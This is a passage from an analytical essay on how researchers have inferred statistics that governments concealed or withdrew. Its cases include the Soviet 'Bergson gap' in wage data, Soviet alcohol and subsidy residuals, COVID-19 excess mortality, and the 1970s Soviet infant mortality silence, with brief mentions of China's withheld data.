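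More recently, Rhodium Group's *The Strategic Logic of China’s Economic Data* (2025) describes official growth of about 5 percent every year since 2022 as implausibly steady. The research firm points to the collapse of the property market and to falling prices, and argues that Beijing would not support the economy with emergency measures if it were really meeting its targets. This last argument is suggestive but not decisive, since emergency measures might be how the government meets them. (China has also withdrawn some series altogether, which a later section covers.)

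Rhodium Group does not think that China's leaders have a secret, accurate growth rate, because compiling national accounts is so laborious that a second set is very unlikely. The leadership probably does not know exactly how much slower than the official rate the economy is growing. Finding no second set of accounts, as in the Soviet case, is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because officials can publish a number they do not believe without having calculated a better one.

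Published numbers can be suspicious even without a proxy to compare them with. In *Underdispersion* (2022), Dmitry Kobak looked for daily COVID-19 case and death counts that varied too little. If cases occur independently at an average of 100 a day, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of 10, the square root of the average. Infections come in clusters, so real counts should vary more than that. Suppose a region reports between 97 and 103 cases every day for two weeks. With independent cases, a single day has about a 27 percent chance of falling in that range, and all 14 days have less than a 1 in 50 million chance. Kobak found counts that were too regular in Russia and several other countries.

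A test for too little variation can show that someone has probably adjusted the counts, but not what the true number was or even whether it was higher. Innocent causes, such as a fixed daily capacity for COVID testing, can also make counts regular, and an official who knows about the test can evade it by adding random noise. The test also works only where theory sets a minimum for natural variation. No such theory exists for yearly economic growth, so the steadiness of China's growth figures is a weaker reason for suspicion than the steadiness of a COVID count.

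### Learning which lies a source avoids

In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that readers can learn which kinds of falsehood a biased source avoids. A liberal who distrusts Fox News, a conservative American channel, would still believe its report of a mass shooting at a named place. News organizations almost never invent such events, even if they slant the explanation. Readers who don't know these limits may believe everything or nothing.

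The British economist Peter Wiles thought that the Soviet authorities were extremely reluctant to falsify totals and preferred to scatter a secret item among other entries under misleading headings. Harrison reports that the archives of the Stalin period suggest Wiles was right about this preference. An analyst who knew about it could trust a total while doubting the labels on its parts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, agreed with Alexander that such limits exist, but argued that they are looser than Alexander allows and have been weakening. He also stressed that keeping track of them takes a lot of effort. This criticism applies more strongly to governments than to newspapers, because rivals can catch a newspaper in a lie within hours, while a false military budget may go undetected for decades.

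According to Rosefielde, Bergson accepted the official Soviet defense budget as accurate until 1975, when American intelligence discovered that the figures for 1969 and 1970 were inaccurate. He had trusted the budget because it had seemed sound in earlier work. A government's honesty about steel is only weak evidence that its defense budget is accurate, because it has more to gain from lying about defense and outsiders are less likely to catch the lie.

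## How can a concealed quantity be worked out from published figures?

In February 1941 Nikolai Voznesenskii, the head of the Soviet planning commission, told a party conference that the country had 30.4 million manual and white-collar workers in 1940, who earned an average of 4,069 rubles each. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of 123.7 billion rubles. But he also said that the planned wage bill for 1941 was over 175 billion, 14 billion more than in 1940, which puts the 1940 wage bill at 161 billion. The employment figures therefore leave about 37 billion rubles unaccounted for.

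Abram Bergson pointed this out in 1947, and economists later called it the Bergson gap. He had used the residual method, which estimates a hidden quantity by subtracting the published parts from the published total.

The method is attractive because an analyst can use it without knowing the publisher's rule for what to release. But the total must equal the sum of its parts, the total and the parts must use the same definitions, and the publisher must not have altered the total to hide the missing figure.

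At the average wage, 37 billion rubles would have paid about 9.2 million people. In 1946, the demographer Frank Lorimer had found far more employed people in the 1939 census than in the regular employment series. Bergson traced the wage gap back to at least 1934. Since the same kind of gap appeared in two sources and over several years, a slip in Voznesenskii's speech could not explain it.

### Candidates for the missing 37 billion

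Bergson first considered bonuses and other payments that the regular wage statistics might have missed. These could account for the whole gap only if Soviet data collection was startlingly inefficient, and they would not explain Lorimer's missing people. Bergson thought it more likely that the statistical office withheld the reports it had on some workers, and he suggested that these were munitions workers and prisoners.

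Collective farmers and the self-employed, who made up most of the working population, were the largest group of candidates. The definitions ruled them out because Voznesenskii's larger total also covered only manual and white-collar workers.

Other Western specialists thought the published figures already included munitions workers, and they favored soldiers and prisoners as the explanation. In 1951 Solomon Schwarz found support for this explanation in a Soviet reference book from 1944. It said the complete wage bill included military personnel and "other categories which are not freely hired", which evidently meant prisoners. The 1948 edition dropped the passage.

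By 1963 Janet Chapman, who worked on Bergson's national income project, had a long list of possibilities that included soldiers, prisoners, Communist Party officials, members of producer cooperatives, hired workers on collective farms, students on work placements and perhaps the police. Bergson estimated that the government employed about 3.5 million prison workers in the late 1930s, and that the armed forces grew from 1.75 million men in 1937 to 3.5 million in 1940.

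The specialists could not tell from the subtraction which of these groups accounted for the largest share of the gap. An analyst could assume more prisoners and fewer soldiers and still reach 37 billion. Everything the specialists knew about the gap's composition came from other evidence, such as Schwarz's reference book.

### What the archives showed

Soviet officials had been puzzling over the same gap. Davies found a top secret memorandum in the archives, sent in August 1940 by Sautin, the head of the statistical office, to Voznesenskii. There were only two copies, and someone had written in all the numbers by hand, presumably so that the typist would not see them.

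The 1939 census had counted about 38.0 million manual and white-collar workers, while a special labor survey that September had found 29.5 million. Sautin tried to account for the difference of 8.5 million:

| Group in the census but not in the labor survey | Sautin's estimate | Reason for the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners and camp staff | 2,500,000 | Secrecy |
| Servicemen | 1,735,000 | Secrecy |
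| Staff of the Communist Party and its youth league | 340,000 | Secrecy |
| Police | 320,000 | Secrecy |
| Domestic servants and others whom private persons hired | 850,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |
| Tractor drivers | 808,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |
| People changing jobs | 600,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |
| Artisans whom the census wrongly recorded as workers | 350,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |
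| Builders and repairers working for private customers | 300,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |
| Smaller groups | 429,000 | Definition or difficulty of counting |

The list adds up to 8.23 million people. Davies classed 59 percent of them as omitted for secrecy and the other 41 percent as the kind of discrepancy found between a census and a labor survey in any country. An analyst who assumed that the Soviet government was hiding all of them would have overstated the secret workforce by more than 3 million.

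Sautin's numbers were rough estimates too. After adjusting for collective farmers who did seasonal work in industry, he still had 630,000 people to explain. He suggested that many of them might be civilians working for the army and navy.

Bergson's totals held up very well. Using data on household incomes and retail trade, he had estimated the full wage bill at 102.7 billion rubles for 1937 and at either 116.3 or 122.8 billion for 1938. The archives give 103 and 123 billion. (His 161 billion for 1940 also matches the archives, but he had taken that number from Voznesenskii.)

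His breakdown was less accurate. The estimate of 3.5 million prison workers looks too high, because the commissariat that ran the camps reported only about 3.1 million prisoners and staff to the census of January 1939, and some of them did not work. He was also wrong about munitions. Regional offices left workers in secret industries out of their returns, but Moscow added them back into the national total. In May 1940 the defense and nonferrous metals commissariats employed 2.14 million of the 29 million people in the published series. Subtraction could not have revealed these workers because the series already included them.

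Some of the missing rubles were extra payments outside the regular wage bill, rather than wages for missing people. A table from the September 1940 labor survey shows 5.8 billion rubles of these payments, about 15 percent of the gap. The bonuses that Bergson had played down may therefore have mattered.

The planning commission's working tables also suggest that the larger published figure included western Ukraine and western Belorussia, which the Soviet Union had just annexed, while the smaller one did not. Without those regions, the full wage bill was about 156 billion rubles, so the difference in territory would explain around 5 billion of the gap without any concealment.

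An observer can therefore tell from a residual that something is missing from one of the figures, but not what it is. Even people with access to the secret data could find this hard to identify. In early 1941 the statistical office asked its regional branches why the census and the labor surveys disagreed. The Irkutsk branch replied that it could not understand why it was being asked, since everyone knew that the census was the only accurate source.

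### Evidence for what a residual contains

Analysts can sometimes infer what an unexplained remainder in published figures contains from its size and how it changes over time. In Soviet statistics on exports to Eastern Europe, the listed goods added up to less than the total. The CIA (1969) concluded that the remainder contained military hardware. The list of civilian goods seemed nearly complete, so unlisted civilian goods were unlikely to account for so large a remainder. The remainder also fluctuated widely, both in rubles and as a share of exports, and changes in unlisted civilian trade could hardly have been large enough to cause these swings.

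The CIA could also check its interpretation of the Soviet residual against other countries' trade statistics, because every shipment should appear in the accounts of two countries. Statistics from Poland, East Germany and Yugoslavia supported that interpretation. Outsiders had no second country's accounts with which to check the Bergson gap.

In 1996 Russia's state arms trading company released some of the hidden figures, publishing totals for 1985 onward that put Soviet arms exports at around $20 billion a year in the late 1980s. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found these totals surprisingly close to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's estimates. This shows that outsiders could estimate a secret trade fairly well, though it does not directly test the CIA's earlier subtraction, because the totals cover a different period and include all customers.

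### Small residuals and large ones

The Soviet government paid farms more for food than it charged for it in the shops, and its statistical office never published the cost of this subsidy. The economist Vladimir Treml found a way to calculate it. Official handbooks gave industrial output at two sets of prices. Output at "branch" prices equaled output at "enterprise" prices plus turnover tax (a sales tax) minus the farm subsidy. Rearranging this gives

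subsidy = output at enterprise prices + turnover tax − output at branch prices

For 1983 the published figures give a subsidy of 751.3 + 102.9 − 800.0 = 54.2 billion rubles. Soviet specialists reported 54.6 billion. Tabata (1989), in *Evaluation of Economic Performance under Gorbachev*, made the same comparison for every year from 1965 to 1986. The two figures were within 1 billion rubles of each other in 15 of the 22 years. The largest gap was in 1986, when the formula gave 65.1 billion and the specialists reported 57.9 billion. Tabata thought the specialists' definitions of the subsidy might differ.

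For 1965, the formula gave a subsidy of 1.9 billion rubles, while the reported subsidy was 3.5 billion. The difference of 1.6 billion was only 0.6 percent of industrial output but nearly half of the reported subsidy. Any error in the large published figures carries over in full to the small amount left over, so analysts can be more confident in a residual that makes up much of the total.

Soviet alcohol sales were hidden in a residual category that consisted mostly of alcohol, which made them easier to estimate. *Soviet and Russian Statistics on Alcohol Consumption and Abuse* (Treml, 1997) reports that the government stopped publishing almost all alcohol statistics in the early 1930s and did not resume for nearly 60 years. It still published retail sales, including a category called "other foodstuffs" that contained drink. Treml's reconstruction for 1966 to 1979 implies that alcohol made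 up between 86 and 90 percent of this category, or about 15 percent of all Soviet retail sales.

Because alcohol makes up such a large share of the category, an analyst can be quite wrong about the other goods and still estimate alcohol sales well. If he assumes the other goods make up 12 percent of the category when the true share is 15 percent, his estimate of alcohol sales will be only 3.5 percent too high.

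To estimate alcohol sales for 1980 to 1983, Tabata followed a suggestion by Treml and assumed that alcohol made up 90 percent of "other foodstuffs". Sales figures published in 1988 imply shares of 92.2 percent for 1984 and 89.8 percent for 1985. The assumption would have understated 1984 alcohol sales by about 2 percent. These figures support the method but do not check Treml's estimates for the earlier years.

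Shares like this can be far less stable in a crisis. A public handbook of 1956 listed sales of "alcoholic and non-alcoholic beverages" for six scattered years. They made up 12.1 percent of retail sales in 1940 and 9.8 percent in 1950, so an analyst drawing a straight line between the two would have estimated about 11 percent for 1945. *Appendix C. Vodka production and sales* compares the handbook with secret ones that the trade ministry printed each year in perhaps a hundred numbered copies. The secret handbooks put vodka alone at 37.9 percent of retail sales in 1945. They put it at 7.2 percent in 1950, so about a quarter of the public "beverages" category that year was not vodka.

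Retail figures also measure only what shops sold, and many households distilled their own spirits, called samogon. Treml estimates that samogon made up from under 30 to over 60 percent of all alcohol consumed. Mikhail Gorbachev began a campaign against drinking in 1985, and consumption of state-produced alcohol per person fell by 67 percent in three years while home distilling grew rapidly. Even an analyst with a perfect estimate of shop sales could therefore have greatly exaggerated the fall in drinking.

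Even so, retail totals measured spending on alcohol much better than official household surveys did. In 1980, the surveys recorded 52 rubles per person, while retail sales came to 204 rubles.

### Deaths above the expected number

Researchers use a similar subtraction to estimate the deaths from an epidemic. Excess mortality is the number of deaths a country registers from all causes minus the number expected in normal conditions. The result does not depend on how many people the country tested or what doctors wrote on death certificates.

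Official COVID-19 tolls depend heavily on which deaths each country counts. *COVID-19 and excess mortality in Russia* notes that countries do not all follow the World Health Organization's definition of a COVID-19 death, and that a fairly mild infection can set off a chain of events that ends in death from another condition. Deaths can also be estimated by multiplying the number of infections by the risk of dying from one, but Simonsen and Viboud (2021) point out in *A comprehensive look at the COVID-19 pandemic death toll* that this requires antibody surveys that few countries have.

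Unlike the Bergson gap, excess mortality requires researchers to forecast the expected figure, because nobody publishes an expected number of deaths. In *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) collected registered deaths for 103 countries and territories in the World Mortality Dataset. For each country, they used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to estimate the usual number in each week or month of the year and a straight-line yearly trend. They extended the trend to forecast deaths in 2020 and used the same forecast for 2021.

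Accounting for the trend made a large difference for Russia, where monthly deaths had been falling by about 2,300 a year. Expected deaths in 2020 were therefore about 7,000 a month lower than the average for the previous five years. From March 2020 to April 2021, Russia registered about 500,000 more deaths than expected, with a standard error of 33,000. Using the five-year average as the baseline would have given an excess of about 400,000.

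Russia's official daily reports had recorded 110,000 COVID-19 deaths by then. Excess deaths were 4.5 times as high.

As with the wage gap, the next step is to ask what else the residual might contain. Overwhelmed hospitals could have let patients with other illnesses die. But in Belgium, weekly deaths roughly doubled at the peak of the first wave, and the excess almost exactly matched the reported COVID-19 deaths, so other causes can explain little of it. Lockdowns appear to have saved lives in the short run. Australia and New Zealand had few infections and registered fewer deaths than expected, probably because influenza spread less. Karlinsky and Kobak estimate that the reduction in influenza alone can lower a country's annual deaths by 3 to 6 percent.

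Researchers who studied excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic cite studies in which changes in deaths from accidents, murders and suicides came to no more than about 1 percent of annual deaths. They subtracted deaths from wars and heat waves separately, including 4,000 each for Armenia and Azerbaijan, which fought a war in 2020. They conclude that excess mortality usually gives a lower bound on the number of COVID-19 deaths.

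Peru provides an unusually direct test of this reasoning. Until early June 2021, its excess deaths were 2.7 times its official COVID-19 toll. The government then adopted a broader definition of a COVID-19 death and revised its past figures. The correlation between weekly excess deaths and weekly reported COVID-19 deaths rose from 0.87 to 0.99, and the ratio fell to 1.0, which means the excess-death estimate had been very close to the toll the government later accepted.

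The Russian figures are harder to interpret because the state published two different tolls. According to *Excess mortality in Russia and its regions compared to high income countries*, the national virus response center had reported 57,015 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. The state statistical service, Rosstat, counted 163,325 from preliminary death certificates, with COVID-19 as the underlying cause in 104,826 and a contributing cause in the rest. Someone who knew only the response center's number would have overestimated how much the state was concealing.

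Karlinsky and Kobak argue that very high ratios strongly suggest deliberate misdiagnosis or underreporting. Their highest were 100 for Tajikistan and 51 for Nicaragua, and they cite earlier work that makes the same argument about Russia. This is plausible, since weak testing alone would have to be very weak indeed to miss 99 deaths in 100. But the subtraction measures only the size of the discrepancy, and evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. In Russia's case, Rosstat also published the monthly deaths that made the calculation possible, so the state was not trying very hard to hide the overall loss of life. (A later section covers estimates of Russian war deaths.)

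Estimates of excess mortality are most vulnerable to a bad forecast. Alexander Nemtsov, a Russian specialist in alcoholism, calculated that Gorbachev's campaign had saved 700,000 lives in Russia between 1985 and 1987. Treml explains that Nemtsov assumed deaths would have kept rising as quickly as they had in 1983 and 1984, when they grew by 4.0 and 5.6 percent, and subtracted the actual deaths from this forecast. Treml rejects the result because growth in those two years was unusually high. If Nemtsov had assumed that deaths would stay at their 1984 level, he would have found fewer than half as many lives saved.

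Karlinsky and Kobak reduced the risk of this error by fitting their forecast to five years of data where available. They also compared it with registered deaths in the first weeks of 2020, before the pandemic reached most countries, and the two agreed well.

### Altered and missing totals

A publisher can defeat the residual method by adjusting the total. Treml learned from interviews with Soviet statistical officials in 1991 and 1992 that their agency had done this with alcohol. Alcohol had made up 10 to 12 percent of the consumption part of national income, so Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign should have lowered economic growth. In the early years of the campaign, the agency secretly subtracted alcohol sales from national income, which raised the reported growth rate by 1 to 2 percentage points. Anyone who used the adjusted national income to work out another hidden item would have included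 the agency's adjustment in the result.

Even before the officials talked, outsiders doubted the official growth of retail trade in 1986. Western experts had already disputed it, and in 1989 Tabata questioned it because alcohol sales had fallen so sharply. He could not tell what the statisticians had done, but he had good reason not to rely on the total.

Officials can also leave the total unchanged and spread the hidden item among the other parts, as they did with prisoners in Soviet censuses. The 1939 instructions required staff to record many prisoners by the work they were doing, such as building a hydroelectric station or cutting timber. An analyst who saw only the main census tables would have found that the parts added up correctly, with no gap to investigate.

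The method cannot be used if the publisher withholds the total. Karlinsky and Kobak wrote to statistical offices that had not posted recent figures for deaths from all causes. Some sent the figures, others never answered, and China's said it did not have the data. Similarly, Soviet government statisticians went on estimating the full wage bill after 1940, but they rarely published the figure and never explained what it included.

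## What did Soviet silence about infant mortality reveal?

The infant mortality rate is the number of children who die before their first birthday per 1,000 live births. The Soviet rate fell from 35.3 in 1960 to 22.9 in 1971, then rose to 24.7, 26.4 and 27.9 over the next three years. After that, the Central Statistical Administration stopped publishing it. Western specialists argued about what the silence meant until the government released figures in the second half of the 1980s, so we can compare their inferences with the withheld numbers.

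Tolts found that the official yearbook continued to state each year that "presently" only 3.2 percent of Soviet newborns died before the age of five. The government later disclosed an infant mortality rate of 31.4 per 1,000 births for 1976, so about 3.1 percent of babies were dying in their first year. Unless almost no Soviet children died between the ages of one and five, the yearbook's statement was out of date.

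A yearbook covering Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization, first replaced the Soviet infant mortality figure with an ellipsis and later dropped the entry. Its life expectancy figures gave readers some idea of how governments in the bloc treated bad news, since Bulgaria updated its figure only when it had improved and Mongolia kept reprinting the 65 years it had reached in the mid-1960s. These details come from an article by the pseudonymous demographer Maksudov, which accompanies the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982). Maksudov found the silence more worrying because Soviet population data had also disappeared in the early 1930s, the years of collectivization and famine.

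### Rebuilding the missing years

In *Rising infant mortality in the U.S.S.R. in the 1970's*, a report issued by the US Bureau of the Census, Davis and Feshbach (1980) reconstructed the missing rates. Christopher Davis was an authority on Soviet health care and Murray Feshbach on Soviet population. They collected local and regional figures from widely scattered Soviet publications and, with some further assumptions, calculated rates for 1975 and 1976. They put the 1976 rate at 31.1.

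Davis and Feshbach also converted the series to Western definitions. Soviet statistics left out babies who died within seven days if they were born before 28 weeks of pregnancy, weighed under a kilogram, or were shorter than 35 centimeters. In American records for 1960, Davis and Feshbach found that such deaths made up 14.4 percent of infant deaths. They raised the Soviet rates by the same percentage, which turns 31.1 into 35.6.

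Maksudov objected that the number of very premature babies probably depends more on the number of births than on the number of infant deaths. He preferred to add the American figure, 3.6 per 1,000, to every year's rate. The choice of method hardly affects the 1976 level, but the rise from 1971 to 1976 stays at 36 percent with a percentage adjustment and falls to 31 percent with a constant addition. Both methods assume, without Soviet evidence, that Soviet mothers had very premature babies about as often as American mothers did.

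Davis and Feshbach then asked why the rate had risen. Births had shifted toward the cities, where infant mortality was lower, which should have reduced the overall rate. More births in the Muslim republics and a larger share of first-born children could explain only a little of the increase. That left social and medical causes, such as drinking among mothers, repeated abortions, poor infant formula and influenza. Davis and Feshbach were cautious about blaming doctors, and wrote that the quality of Soviet medicine "has probably not deteriorated".

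### Signs of a failing system

The French demographer Emmanuel Todd drew a much larger conclusion. In *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall"), published in 1976, he argued that the Soviet system was decomposing. Rising infant mortality became the best-known part of his evidence, though the published figures showed only three years of increase when he wrote. Lovett cites the book to show that Western scholars knew about the poor health of Soviet citizens.

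The Soviet Union's collapse 15 years later is weak evidence that the rise in infant mortality in the early 1970s was a sign of a failing state. By 1989 the official rate had fallen to 22.7, slightly below its 1971 low.

Nick Eberstadt (1981), in *The New York Review of Books*, used Davis and Feshbach's report to argue that the Soviet Union was in "a devastating health crisis". He thought its social order might be in deadly decay, and he quoted an estimate by Feshbach that infant mortality could by then be as high as 40 on Western definitions. He also wrote that the Soviet statistical office had reported a rise of more than a third between 1970 and 1975, but the office had published no such figure. In its data, the rate rose by 13 percent between 1970 and 1974. To get a rise of more than a third, one has to start from the low of 1971 and end with Davis and Feshbach's estimate for 1976.

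Eberstadt had better evidence about adults. Between 1960 and 1975 the death rate rose by over 30 percent among people in their forties and by nearly 20 percent among those in their fifties, and he thought men's life expectancy might have dropped by four years since 1965. The later record supports him, as Lovett reports that men lived three and a half years less at the end of Brezhnev's rule than at its beginning.

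The sociologist Albert Szymanski replied in *The New York Review of Books* that November. He accepted that more babies were dying but blamed the side effects of progress. More mothers worked, more infants went to day care and drank formula, and influenza epidemics struck every year from 1971 to 1976. He expected the long decline in infant mortality to resume.

Szymanski also argued that the increase was mostly in Central Asia, where the estimated rate rose from 34 to 46 between 1970 and 1975. For Russia he compared five-year averages, which barely changed, from 23.3 to 23.0. These averages hide a rise in the yearly figures that Maksudov used, where Russia's rate went from 21 in 1971 to 24 in 1976, a much smaller increase than the national one.

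### Better counting in Central Asia

In June 1981, Alexander Smirnov, who worked on population at the Soviet State Planning Committee, offered a different explanation. He admitted an apparent rise in infant mortality of at least 13 percent over two decades but said he was convinced that it reflected better collection of statistics, especially in the Central Asian republics, according to *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Soviet Union notes rise in its infant mortality* (1981).

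Smirnov had an obvious motive for saying this, but the explanation is plausible. If families in remote villages bury babies without reporting the deaths, the official rate is too low. When registration improves, the rate rises even if no more babies die than before.

Under the Soviet definition, a very premature baby who died on the sixth day did not count at all, while one who died on the eighth counted as both a birth and an infant death. Slightly more accurate records of when babies died could therefore raise the reported infant mortality rate.

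Maksudov tested the idea with the residual method. The Central Asian republics and some Caucasian ones did not publish their rates, but he had the national rate, rates for Russia and the western republics, and each region's share of births. In 1976 Russia had 45 percent of Soviet births and a rate of 24, and the western republics had 25 percent and a rate of 18. Together these regions contributed 0.45 × 24 + 0.25 × 18 = 15.3 to the national rate of 31.1. The other 15.8 must have come from the remaining 30 percent of births, in what he called the East, so the eastern rate was 15.8/0.30, or about 53.

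| Year | Soviet rate | Eastern rate by subtraction | Eastern rate as Maksudov corrected it | Soviet rate after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35.3 | 36 | 48 | 38 |
| 1965 | 27.2 | 34 | 45 | 30 |
| 1970 | 24.7 | 34 | 45 | 28 |
| 1971 | 22.9 | 33 | 44 | 26 |
| 1972 | 24.7 | 35 | 46 | 28 |
| 1973 | 26.4 | 42 | 47 | 28 |
| 1974 | 27.9 | 44 | 48 | 29 |
| 1976 | 31.1 | 53 | 53 | 31 |

The eastern rate, in the third column, was 46 in 1959, fell by more than a fifth in a single year, stayed almost flat for 12 years and then rose by half in four. Maksudov could think of no medical or social reason for this pattern, and the supposed eastern rate in 1960 was slightly lower than Russia's rate of 37. He concluded that the East had failed to report many infant deaths in the 1960s and had begun to report them in the 1970s.

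To correct for this, he assumed that the true eastern rate had risen by about 10 percent, as in Russia and Ukraine. A 10 percent rise to 53 implies a rate of 48 in the early 1970s, though he settled on about 45. He then estimated that the real national increase was only 10 to 15 percent. The correction cuts the rise from 26 percent to 11 if measured from 1970, and from 36 percent to 19 if measured from 1971, an unusually good year.

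The weakness of this calculation is that most of the result comes from Maksudov's own assumption. If eastern mortality rose only as much as Russian mortality, the national rise has to be small. His table shows that better registration could account for much of the recorded increase, and the strange path of the eastern rate is a good reason to suspect that it did. But infant mortality in Central Asia could also have actually risen in the 1970s, for some of the reasons Szymanski gave.

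The Soviet record would have been poor even without any real increase in infant mortality. Maksudov estimated that the Soviet rate, on Western definitions, never fell below 30. Between 1960 and 1977, the American rate fell from 26 to 15 and the West German rate from 34 to 17. He thought the Soviet failure to improve was what needed explaining.

Eberstadt had rejected the registration argument in a footnote, because a planned economy needs reliable numbers and the Soviet statistical system had been sophisticated for decades. Bergson defended Soviet output data in a similar way, but the reasoning is less convincing for infant deaths, since planners needed accurate steel figures and an unreported death in a village caused them no shortages.

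His evidence from cities was more relevant, because registration was probably better there. Davis and Feshbach had found rates for 20 cities in 1970 and 1974, and infant mortality had risen in 13 of them, spread over every major region. But if rises and falls were equally likely, 13 or more of the 20 cities would show a rise about 13 percent of the time. The city data suggest, but do not prove, that part of the increase was real.

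The death rate of children aged one to four fell by 5 percent while the infant rate was rising. This counts somewhat against Eberstadt, because a general collapse in health care should have harmed toddlers too. Better registration in the villages also doesn't explain the pattern well, since it should have raised recorded deaths among toddlers as well as infants. The best explanations are changes in how officials recorded deaths in the first days of life, or illnesses that mainly killed the youngest.

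The CIA analyst who reviewed Maksudov's article disliked its main thesis, that wars and famines had left an unusually hardy population whose death rates were now returning to normal. But the analyst agreed that much of the rise in infant mortality could come from more complete reporting in the southern republics. That agreement is some evidence for the reporting explanation, because the CIA had little reason to make excuses for Soviet health care.

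Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver gave the most skeptical assessment in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986). They argued that the evidence for any real increase since 1971 was weak, because even minor improvements in registration could change the reported rate a great deal. They also thought that the Soviet definition left out more deaths than Davis and Feshbach had allowed for. Even with complete registration, they wrote, the reported rates would need to rise by 22 to 25 percent to match the World Health Organization's definition. In a later study, *Trends in Mortality of the Soviet Population*, they similarly concluded that the true long-term trend in overall mortality was better than the official figures suggested, although the true level was usually worse.

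### The released figures

In October 1986 the Soviet government published infant mortality rates for the first time in 12 years. They were 24.7 for 1970, 27.3 for 1980 and 26.0 for 1985, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *The World* (1986). These figures leave out the low of 1971 and the peak of 1976, which makes the increase look like only 11 percent. The government may have chosen those years simply because they are round numbers.

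The peak came out in 1989. Writers still give it as either 31.1 or 31.4. The first number is Davis and Feshbach's estimate, and the second is the official rate, which Tolts takes from a volume that the Soviet statistical committee published that year. (Lovett uses 31.1, from an article of 1990, so the estimate seems to have survived in the literature after the official figure appeared.)

Davis and Feshbach had therefore come within 1 percent of a number that the Soviet government was keeping secret. The match confirms the simplest reading of the silence, which is that the reported rate kept worsening after publication stopped. It does not confirm that 31 babies in 1,000 were dying, because Davis and Feshbach's method reproduced the Soviet count along with its errors.

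People who extended the trend beyond 1976 did much worse. In his reply to Szymanski, Eberstadt added Smirnov's 13 percent to the rate of 20 years earlier and concluded that at least 42 and perhaps 45 Soviet babies in 1,000 were now dying. He did not show his calculation, but 13 percent above the 1960 rate of 35.3 is about 40, and the 14.4 percent adjustment to Western definitions brings that to nearly 46. The official rate for 1980 was 27.3. The same adjustment raises it to 31, and even Anderson and Silver's larger adjustment raises it only to 34.

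Eberstadt's reasoning was partly sensible, because a Soviet planner had no motive to exaggerate his country's problems and an embarrassing admission normally deserves extra weight. But Smirnov's statement cannot have been right as the newspaper printed it, since the official rate fell by 23 percent between 1960 and 1980. The published rates for 1970 and 1974 do differ by 13 percent, so he or the reporter may have confused the period. Eberstadt also cited the increase without mentioning that Smirnov had attributed it to better statistics.

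The mistake affected the rest of his argument. Eberstadt argued that the Muslim republics could not be responsible for the whole increase because their rate would have to be around 100, which was hard to believe. That figure is correct if the national rate is 45 and the rate everywhere else is 15. With a national rate of 31.1, Maksudov's figure of 53 for the Muslim republics is enough to explain the increase.

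Maksudov and Szymanski were closer to the truth in expecting infant mortality to start falling again. Maksudov reasoned that it was falling almost everywhere else and that the Soviet Union had so far followed the West with a delay. He did not know that the official rate had already dropped by 13 percent between 1976 and 1980. Officials kept the rate secret through those years of improvement, perhaps because it was still far above the low of 1971. The continued silence was therefore not a sign that the rate was still rising.

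Some of the later improvement may not have been real. Lovett cites a former Soviet statistician's account of a network of hospitals that obscured infant deaths before the figures reached the statistical offices. If hospitals obscured more deaths as the subject became more sensitive, the official rate could have fallen faster than the true one.

### The censors' rule

Lovett's archival research shows that the censors' index of forbidden information typically restricted population statistics rather than banning them outright. One typical entry prohibited data on mortality by cause "without the permission of the Central Statistical Administration". The same kind of rule covered infant mortality and death rates by age, so the office that held the figures also decided whether anyone could print them.

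This discretion made the silence informative, because the office could permit publication when the news was good, as it did for Belorussia and the Baltic republics.

The index became stricter in 1976. The new edition added several kinds of data for 1975 onward:

- the population of economic regions and of towns with fewer than 50,000 people
- the number of schoolchildren or workers in a given area
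- the sex of newborns
- accidents at work

Lovett does not list infant mortality among the additions to the index, although its disappearance attracted the most attention abroad. Censors suppressed clearly bad news whether or not the index mentioned it, and statisticians usually withheld it before censors could intervene. One statistician who helped produce the life expectancy figure that rounded up to 70 recalled that, after mortality tables stopped appearing, his colleagues did not discuss publishing them.

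An earlier case shows that the direction of the trend mattered. In 1964 the medical demographer Arkadii Merkov wrote in a draft paper for a United Nations conference that Soviet child mortality had fallen more than 8.5-fold but was still higher than in comparable countries. Two reviewers from the statistical office repeatedly crossed the sentence out, and one told him to compare how much each country had reduced its rate since 1911–13. Merkov resisted some of their demands, and information on infant mortality stayed in the paper. The Soviet rate was high but falling, so officials could present it as progress, which they could no longer do ten years later, when it was rising.

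The reviewers had more success with the general death rate. Merkov's draft adjusted for age and gave 7.3 deaths per 1,000 people in the Soviet Union and 6.9 in England and France. The final version used unadjusted rates of 7.5 and 11.9. Because the Soviet population was younger, this made the country look much healthier, as any specialist would have noticed.

Officials also withheld figures out of habit. One of the reviewers, Peter Podyachikh, ordered Merkov to remove a chart of the population by age because nobody had cleared the data for publication. Merkov answered that he had taken it from page three of Podyachikh's own book, published three years earlier. Even so, the final paper showed the data in less detail. Because of this habit, a single missing table is weak evidence of anything, while the end of a prominent series that had appeared for years is much stronger evidence.

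In a 1982 memo, the CIA noted that the Soviet government had not published the population's age distribution from the 1979 census, and inferred that it was probably embarrassed by rising mortality. Tolts later showed that the pressure to withhold such data had come from the armed forces, for reasons of military secrecy. Silence is weaker evidence of bad news when it could have an innocent explanation like this, and the CIA had not allowed for that. Its inference was better supported for infant mortality, because officials removed those figures for political reasons.

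Lovett cites the demographer Alain Blum, who found that Soviet secrecy encouraged speculation in the West and sometimes led scholars to assume that conditions were worse than they were. Eberstadt's estimate of 42 to 45 is an example.

The Soviet officials who stopped publishing the infant mortality rate did not know the true rate and were reacting to the reported one. Their silence was good evidence that the reported rate had worsened, but it could not show whether more babies were dying or more of their deaths were being registered. Outsiders could have made progress on that question with yearly figures from the Central Asian republics, but officials did not publish those either.

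## What do the series withdrawn by China and Russia show?

China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate after a run of worsening figures, much as the Soviet Union had done with its infant mortality rate, but China resumed publication within six months. The rate, which covers people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities, had been above 20 percent since April 2023 and rose from 20.8 percent in May to a record 21.3 percent in June, as Jennings reported in *China investors vexed as economic data slips into information black hole*.

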